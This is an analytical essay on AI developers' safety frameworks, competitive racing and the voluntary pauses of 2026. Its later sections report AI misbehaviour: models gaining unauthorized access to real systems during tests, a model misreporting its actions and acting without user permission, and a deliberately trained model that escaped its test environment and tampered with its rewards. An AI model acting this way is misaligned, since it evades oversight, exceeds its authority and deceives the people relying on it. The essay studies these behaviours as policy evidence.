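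Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and the market make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Liability could do the same for AI developers, but a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that in court, even if its model does $1 trillion of damage. Liability therefore deters the largest disasters least, relative to the harm they cause.

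Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so a hazard low enough for the firms to prefer racing could still be far too high for everyone else. They note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also cared about losses to society.

### Whether deploying first wins

The prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on how much a company earns by shipping alone. Suppose it gets 6 in sales instead of 8, and the company that holds gets 4 instead of 2. With the smaller accident losses, if the rival holds, holding gives 5 and shipping gives 4. If the rival ships, holding gives 2 and shipping gives 1. Holding is better in both cases, even without trust or a fine.

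Askell and colleagues give good reasons to expect some advantage from deploying first. The first company in a market can win customers who find it costly to switch later, and can secure scarce staff, data and hardware before its rivals. But later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulation. Askell and colleagues cite earlier studies arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of going first, and they treat a first-mover advantage in AI as an assumption that may prove wrong.

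The history of chatbots supports both sides. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Anthropic and Google opened their own chatbots to the public in March 2023. Going first made OpenAI's product famous but did not shut the others out, and Anthropic was successful enough to go public in 2026. This is only one case, and nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have earned by going first.

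Some people expect a much more decisive win, in which the first company or country to build a sufficiently advanced AI gains lasting power over the rest. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, which is mainly about countries, argues that this outcome is far from obvious and that racing has larger downsides than its supporters think. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* explicitly includes the size of the winner's advantage in its model of two countries. If the advantage is small, the loser does almost as well as the winner as long as the technology is safe, so neither country has much reason to take extra risks. But leaders who believe the winner takes everything will race even if they are mistaken.

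Being first to develop a model may also matter more than being first to sell it. A company that delays a release can still use the model internally to write code and run experiments, so it loses sales but may still keep up with its rivals' research. If AI is speeding up AI research as much as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, a pause in development could do the company much more harm, because it would also fall behind on later models. A promise to halt development is therefore probably the hardest kind to keep while rivals continue.

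## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

A company that fears losing ground to less careful rivals can write that fear into its safety framework. The result is a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise whose content depends on what rival developers do. It can take three forms:

- The company may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.
- The company will match rivals whose safeguards are better than its own.
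- The company will hold back a dangerous model while it is clearly ahead of everyone else.

OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards. Anthropic had a similar permission until February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and promised to match rivals with better safeguards and to hold back while it is ahead.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not use comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It sets itself four conditions:

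- It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed in this way.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

The promise to share information is easy to miss because it does not appear in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework.

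The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In the clause's defense, OpenAI can rewrite the whole framework whenever it likes, and an exception with published conditions is stricter than that. The clause might also discourage rivals from weakening their safeguards. Economists have pointed out that when shops promise to match any lower price, prices can stay high, because a competitor that cuts its price wins few customers. Similarly, a developer gains less by weakening its safeguards if it expects OpenAI to follow. But OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, so it can never lower its safeguards to the rival's level, and the threat of following does nothing about a company whose safeguards are already weak.

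Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's safeguards even when the four conditions are not met. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. Another company's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might include this comparison, but it can summarize or redact that reasoning.

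OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment under the clause publicly, and it does not appear to have done so, so it has probably never used the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI instead tightened its safeguards, adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. It did not wait for rivals to do the same.

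OpenAI may drop the clause when it rewrites its framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In November, OpenAI described those practices more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it does not appear to have published a full replacement for the Preparedness Framework.

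Even if OpenAI used the clause, its legal framework's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk would still apply. A court or the European Commission could question what the company considers acceptable.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had the firmest wording. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the matching safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

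That version dealt with rivals in a footnote. Anthropic would measure a model's danger against what people could already do with sources such as search engines and textbooks, and it deliberately left other companies' language models out of the comparison. It wrote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments.

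The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider, as Williams and Freund point out. By May 2025 it applied if any frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

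This reservation was looser than OpenAI's clause because Anthropic could use it before the rival had a dangerous model, and did not promise to remain safer than the rival. But OpenAI's clause has no equivalent of Anthropic's duty to press for regulation.

Readers could easily overlook the reservation because it was in a footnote about how the company changes its policy. In the main text, Anthropic still promised to pause training a model that needed stronger security until that security was in place. This helps explain why so many people felt misled in 2026.

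Since version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has listed the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two columns differ most for the most dangerous models. If a model could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply at least its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that such a model would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably involve security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model. For models that automate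 research, it recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of its AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the split. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to convince anyone else to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites says the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought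 this would defeat their purpose.

These reasons rested on a collective-action problem. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened.

Williams and Freund think the change is smaller than it looks, because the footnote had already made every commitment conditional. In their account, the starting point changed. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals lagged behind, but it now starts with looser ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

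With perfect information, a company might end up with the same safeguards under either approach. The two approaches differ when nobody is sure what rivals are doing, or nobody gets around to deciding. In those cases, Anthropic's old policy kept strict safeguards in place until someone made the case for lowering them, while the new policy keeps looser ones until someone makes the case for raising them.

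Anthropic also changed its mind about how to prevent a race to the bottom. In 2023 it refused to let rivals' models affect its standards, but in 2026 it proposed commitments that depend on what rivals do.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic lists those commitments in an appendix to the policy. They are the same in version 3.4, the current one.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay a model? |
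|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
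| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Until November 2026, the company had not said that it had, so neither promise to delay could affect a model it had already built unless it changed that finding. The promises may matter more now, but Anthropic can meet the threshold through its overall pace of progress, which is not a property of any single model, so it also has to decide which models count.

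The appendix does not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which it has a highly capable model almost ready and a rival is about to deploy an equally capable one with weak safeguards. None of the three scenarios applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, and this rival has no better safeguard to copy. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay in this situation.

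If five competitors had excellent safeguards, a sixth with poor ones would be enough to free Anthropic from having to match the overall standard of the five. Anthropic would still have to try to adopt any of their safeguards that were better than its own and no more expensive, but it would not have to delay a model until it had done so.

On April 2, 2026, in version 3.1, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. Its website described this as a clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause. Any company is free to pause, so this description understates the change. "Strongly consider" at least implies that Anthropic will weigh the question seriously, though an outsider would struggle to prove that it hadn't. The pause in general releases that Amodei announced in November shows that the company will sometimes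 do more than the three scenarios require.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do, but whatever they do, the company promises to maintain or improve its protections against people who want to use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. It could drop that promise only by amending the policy.

### When marginal risk carries the decision

In the case that isn't covered, Anthropic would probably argue that going ahead adds little risk because rivals' models are already dangerous. This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others.

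Suppose each of two companies' models has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The second model may add almost no risk if the danger is misuse and the same criminals could use either model. But if the danger is that each model could independently escape its developer's control, the second raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 10% to 19%. That increase of 9 percentage points is nearly the 10 it would add if the first model did not exist.

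Even for misuse, the argument fails if every company relies on it. If four companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would achieve little, because criminals would switch to the other three. All four models then stay on sale, although withdrawing all of them would remove the danger.

Anthropic's policy attaches extra duties to the argument. If the company determines that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, its Risk Report must also cover:

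- how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Separately, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

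The required disclosures do not make any model safer, but they could still be useful. If a leading developer reported that the industry's risk was high and went ahead anyway, legislators would have a strong reason to act. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would have the same effect as a pause. A company would have to give something up to pause, so pausing would show that it believed its own warning.

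They also prefer dropping the old promise to keeping it and relying on the footnote, because relying on the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. That temptation remains under the new policy, because Anthropic still analyzes its own marginal risk.

### Who decides that a condition is met

In every case, the company that would benefit decides, through the same executives who approve its releases. Neither company gives an outsider a say in whether a rival's conduct has met the condition.

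Developers that make these commitments also have to judge rivals on poor evidence. A developer can buy access to a competitor's public model, try to break its safeguards and read the competitor's reports. It usually cannot see the competitor's unreleased models, how the competitor monitors its own staff's use of them, or how well it protects its weights. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgment.

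Anthropic's promise to hold back while ahead is especially hard to apply because it requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, and competitors have good reason to hide how close they are. METR needed internal data to see how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic has no such access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, let alone to developers in China.

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI has to rigorously confirm a rival's conduct before it lowers its safeguards, so if it is unsure, they should stay in place. Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so if it is unsure, it is free to go ahead. Its May 2025 policy required it to treat one of its own models as having crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise, but Anthropic has no similar rule for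 uncertainty about competitors.

Each company has a commercial interest in some of these findings. OpenAI has more freedom to relax its safeguards if a rival's look weak. Anthropic can avoid a delay if its lead looks small, or if even one competitor looks careless. The people making these judgments may be sincere, but they will often have to choose between plausible readings of thin evidence, and one reading will let them release a valuable model.

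Outsiders can easily check only one of OpenAI's four conditions, whether it publicly acknowledged the adjustment. The promise to remain "more protective" would be harder to check because OpenAI's own standard is too vague for a reliable comparison with a rival's safeguards, a weakness that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized. The comparison could also have no single answer, since a rival might be better at blocking dangerous questions and worse at protecting its weights.

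### Three developers and a falling standard

A hypothetical example shows what can happen when several companies are permitted to lower their safeguards. Suppose that developers A, B and C have safeguards rated 8, 5 and 2 out of 10, and that each may lower its own to 0.1 above those of the company rated just below it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| A falls to just above B | 5.1 | 5 | 2 |
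| B falls to just above C | 5.1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A falls to just above B again | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2 |

The average rating drops from 5 to 2.1, although C has changed nothing. At every step, the company that lowered its safeguards could truthfully say they were still more protective than those of the rival it was responding to. The order of the moves does not matter, since A could have gone straight from 8 to 2.2 if B had moved first.

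OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this. Suppose each company's yearly chance of a serious accident, in percent, is 10 minus its rating. The chances start at 2%, 5% and 8%, which gives 15 expected accidents in a century, and end at 7.8%, 7.9% and 8%, which gives almost 24. A company that applied the condition honestly could not approve an increase that large.

But A could get from 8 to 2.2 in 29 steps of 0.2. Each step would add 0.2 expected accidents in a century, which a company could plausibly describe as no meaningful increase. To prevent this, the company would have to measure every adjustment against its original safeguards, not against the previous adjustment. OpenAI's clause does not specify which baseline OpenAI would use.

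The condition does less to prevent the fall if the main danger is misuse. C is so careless that criminals can already use its model, so A and B might lower their safeguards a long way without much effect on the overall risk, and still satisfy the condition.

If C improved its safeguards to 4, A and B would have to raise theirs above 4 to remain more protective. In this example, improving the weakest company's safeguards therefore raises the final standard more than any promise from A would. A legal minimum of 5 would keep safeguards from falling below 5.

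Real companies have other reasons to keep their safeguards, including the law, their reputations and their staff's views. OpenAI's apparent decision not to use its clause suggests that these reasons have some influence. But Anthropic's old reservation would have allowed an even larger drop in safeguards than the one in the example, because the company had not promised to keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's.

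### How matching could raise standards

Suppose instead that A, B and C each promise to match the best safeguards among them. B and C rise to 8, which raises the average from 5 to 8. If A later improves to 9, the others follow. A also risks less by spending money on safety, because its rivals will soon have the same expense.

Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards is more modest. It covers only improvements that cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and it does not require a delay. Williams and Freund still consider it valuable and want other companies to copy it. If B and C made the same promise, B might rise from 5 to 8 while C, with less money and fewer engineers, rose only from 2 to 4. That would still be a large improvement. But if A had promised to maintain a high standard only while every competitor did, C's rating of 4 would release A from its promise.

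Promises to match competitors also raise safeguards only if some company goes first. If all three companies start at 2 and promise to match the best, they can keep their promises forever by staying at 2. If each promises to adopt strong safeguards once the others have, they are in much the same position as the hunters in a stag hunt, where each needs a reason to trust the others.

A matching arrangement can fail when competitors misjudge each other, even if all of them are careful. Suppose A and B both have safeguards rated 7, but enough of their work is secret that each rates the other at 5. If they may lower their standards when a rival's seem lower, both could fall to 5.1 because each wrongly believes the other is careless. If they have instead promised to match each other, neither sees anything to match, and they miss the chance to copy each other's best ideas.

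To avoid this, the companies would need a common way to measure safeguards. The same outside testers could spend the same number of hours trying to break each company's protections and report how far they got. The UK AI Security Institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would be much more useful to OpenAI's rivals if they could compare it with an identical test of their own models.

Testing public models would not be enough to verify a promise to match, because the promise should also cover the security of model weights and the use of unreleased models, which someone would have to inspect inside each company. METR's staff at Anthropic have roughly this kind of access, but a competitor deciding whether to match Anthropic would want the same evaluators, or equally good ones, at every other developer.

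The evaluators' reports would also have to be timely. If A learned in June that B had weakened its safeguards in March, A could have spent three months and a lot of money matching a standard that no longer existed. Spot checks and an agreement to tell the evaluators about changes in advance would help.

OpenAI now accepts that companies cannot arrange all of this themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing AI development through collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives and "facilitate monitoring and coordination". OpenAI promised detailed proposals soon.

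A developer that refused inspection would be a serious problem for any commitment that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' overall standard applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, highly capable models. If one of them kept its safeguards secret, Anthropic might never get that evidence, and the promise would not apply even if those safeguards were excellent.

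## Whether one developer holding back makes anyone safer

A developer that cannot tell what its rivals are doing can still hold back on its own. Anthropic promised in 2023 to do this if necessary, but dropped the promise in February 2026, partly because it had come to think that pausing alone could make the world less safe. By December, both Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily stopped or delayed some of their work, so there is now some evidence of what a company loses by holding back and what doing so achieves.

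### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that because the total risk from AI depends on all developers, a careful developer could do harm by pausing alone. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. When the policy changed, Firstpost quoted co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

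Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds a political argument. He thinks developers will spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show that their models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025 over the weapons risk from Claude Opus 4. More than nine months later, despite running a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

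Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see the pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a company is more credible proposing a general slowdown if it is winning.

He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to commit to pausing. He also predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down significantly because of a safety framework.

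Williams and Freund partly support Anthropic because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain a commitment it won't follow. That is a good argument against promising to pause, but it doesn't show whether pausing would do any good.

### What the companies held back in 2026

| | Trigger | What the company gave up | Who decided when it ended | Whether rivals followed |
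|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A security incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Two weeks of some training, and its largest planned run, on hold with no end date | OpenAI | Anthropic also paused some training, after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic, August | Claude models that gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests | Several weeks of its riskier training | Anthropic | OpenAI had paused separately |
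| OpenAI, September | Poor results on alignment tests | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, which abandoned the release | No rival appears to have withheld a model in response |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to require better security and alignment | At least six weeks before pretraining its next model | Anthropic, which can extend the delay | No rival appears to have matched it by December 5 |

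After models under test reached another company's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the models it meant to release next. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework also called for a slowdown once the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

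OpenAI wrote that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It kept its largest run on hold to gather more evidence from smaller runs that its models would behave as intended, and OpenAI itself would decide when it had enough evidence.

This is a partial counterexample to Karnofsky's prediction, because a framework called for a slowdown and OpenAI slowed down. But the incident gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down, and two weeks may not count as a significant slowdown.

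Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Then, on August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed, but some was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

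Anthropic also described a less dramatic slowdown in April, months before the summer's incidents. It froze all changes to its main reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) notes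 in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal had reported it.

OpenAI shelved the model but kept working on later ones, which it expected to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident prompted it. Dario Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and could wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving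 more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

### Whether anyone had to force them

These cases show that companies sometimes make sacrifices for safety without an enforcer, contrary to what some critics of voluntary frameworks say. OpenAI abandoned a model it had already trained, and Anthropic delayed the start of its next one by six weeks, though no outsider ordered them to.

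But the companies were under pressure from more than just enforcers. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI by September, and the European Commission had gained the power in August to fine developers. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

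Safety and commercial interest also overlapped. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts does not want one that misreports its actions or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had cared only about its customers. The case would be stronger evidence of costly restraint if the model had served customers very well but endangered other people.

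Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if a pause announced so publicly were fake, an employee would probably expose it. That is reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic can see when it would otherwise have started pretraining.

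None of these cases tests the situation that worries Anthropic most, a long pause while a less careful rival takes the lead. The known interruptions lasted weeks, apart from OpenAI's hold on its largest run, which had no stated end. Both companies are also among the best-funded in the industry. Anthropic's public offering raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay, so it could afford a delay that might ruin a smaller developer.

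### Whether rivals slow down too

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, but each had its own incidents to deal with, so one was not necessarily following the other. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Nolan also describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers.

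That competition is some evidence that rivals don't simply carry on when one developer holds back. A company may not want to be the only one that did nothing after a frightening summer. But both companies had seen their own models misbehave, which suggests that shared alarm influences companies more than one company's example does.

For at least the first few days, the response to Anthropic's November delay was mostly talk. OpenAI repeated its support for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such limits would help, but less than other ways of slowing down.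 A developer also gives up much less by proposing a common limit than by adopting one alone.

A costly pause might still persuade people by showing that a company believes its own warnings. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 gives this some support. The company judged the model too good at hacking for general release and first gave it to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded to the model by calling for a German AI safety institute. She may have been reacting to the model's abilities rather than to Anthropic's decision to withhold it, but that decision made the danger harder to dismiss as marketing.

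Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf is less convincing in a case like this, because outsiders could understand the danger. It applies better to a pause based on a general concern about the next model. Yet Anthropic's November delay was that kind of pause, and it did not visibly damage the company's standing.

A pause can influence others only if they know about it. Anthropic does not appear to have announced its April freeze at the time, so it may have improved Anthropic's own models but could hardly have encouraged anyone else to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Rivals can't plan around a pause if they learn about it afterward and can't see the judgment that determines when it ends.

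### How much time a pause buys

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The group estimates this with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. It adds a restriction to the model and measures how much later certain abilities arrive. The results vary widely between simulations, so the group reports the median. A six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic is postponing only one stage of training. Its researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, and can use some of what they learn when pretraining begins.

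Lifland compares this with a different kind of restraint, in which a developer waits before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer one.

| Restraint | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
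| A 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model for both a 60-day and a 14-day wait, and found that the shorter one would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These figures assume that developers keep waiting for as long as AI is accelerating its own development. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

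The agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on the same model. Lifland also favors a much longer slowdown, which gives him some reason to present Anthropic's step as inadequate. But he says the estimate of two to three days is probably slightly too low, which someone trying to belittle the delay would not volunteer. Even if the true effect were ten times larger, it would be under a month, whereas Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

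Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because delaying the start of one training run is different from delaying the arrival of a dangerous ability. If Anthropic sells its next model six weeks late, it could lose a lot of revenue but barely change how soon AI can automate research.

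This makes the delay less useful for slowing dangerous capabilities, but it also weakens the argument against delaying. A three-day delay can't let the least careful developer get very far ahead, and Anthropic can't consistently fear a large loss of research leadership from a delay that hardly slows its research. Its objection is much stronger against stopping research altogether, which is also what it would take to delay dangerous capabilities for long.

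The six weeks could have benefits beyond the delay itself if Anthropic uses them to make its weights harder to steal. The AI Futures Project's figure does not measure the risk of theft.

### How far behind the others are

If Anthropic paused, another developer would eventually catch up. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Independent measurements of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest a similar or smaller gap. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on December 3. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, had found in October that open-weight models were six to seven months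 behind in cybersecurity.

A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but less than a quarter of a six-month one. So the leaders probably have room for a short pause, though less against each other than against the developers of open-weight models. They may also have more room than this, since public comparisons leave out stronger models that they use internally but haven't released.

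A developer's lead over its rivals also limits what it can achieve by withholding a model. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and open-weight models will be able to do the same in six months. Criminals will eventually get the ability whatever the first developer does. But if the developer gives its model only to defenders for those six months, they can repair some of the flaws first. This helps even if no rival slows down, as long as rivals have not caught up yet.

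A follower's present speed is also a poor guide to how fast it would move if the leader stopped. Followers copy the leader's research and products, and sometimes train on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies began to fall behind once Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If he is right, a leader that withholds a model also slows some of its followers.

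Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes part of this point, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks the good a leader can do by setting an example outweighs this effect. Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress depends on the leaders. The amount probably differs between a well-funded rival with its own researchers and a company that mostly copies.

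### The harm a developer can prevent by itself

One developer's care can lower the total risk, even though that total depends on everyone. This is especially true when the danger is that the developer's own model escapes control, rather than that criminals misuse it.

Anthropic has experimental evidence that its own choices affect safety. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that they could. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own rewards and was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several models that Anthropic had released.

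The experiment exaggerates the danger of ordinary training, because Anthropic chose the worst environments on purpose. But during its April freeze, the company found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and put those environments back into use only after fixing them. That work took about a month and made Anthropic's models safer whether or not OpenAI did the same.

Anthropic could reply that it did this without halting all development, and that an indefinite pause would add little. That seems a fair defense of working at the frontier, but it does not justify training or releasing a particular model before its problems are fixed, because the flaws in Anthropic's own environments remain however careless its rivals are.

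### Whether pausing costs influence

Anthropic's remaining premise is that a developer needs to stay near the front to do useful safety research and be heard. This is partly plausible, because researchers need access to the most advanced models to study how those models fail, and governments are more likely to consult a company whose products they use.

Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that smaller, visible sacrifices can instead increase a company's influence by attracting people its rivals want. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

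Investors did not punish the November delay either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. Investors may have been reacting to weekend rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, or they may have been pleased that the delay was so short. Still, this case offers little support for the claim that a company loses its standing as soon as it slows down.

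A year without new models would be much more serious. Customers would leave, and some researchers would want to work on newer systems elsewhere. Anthropic could keep studying the models it had, but it would know less and less about its rivals' latest ones.

### When every developer reasons this way

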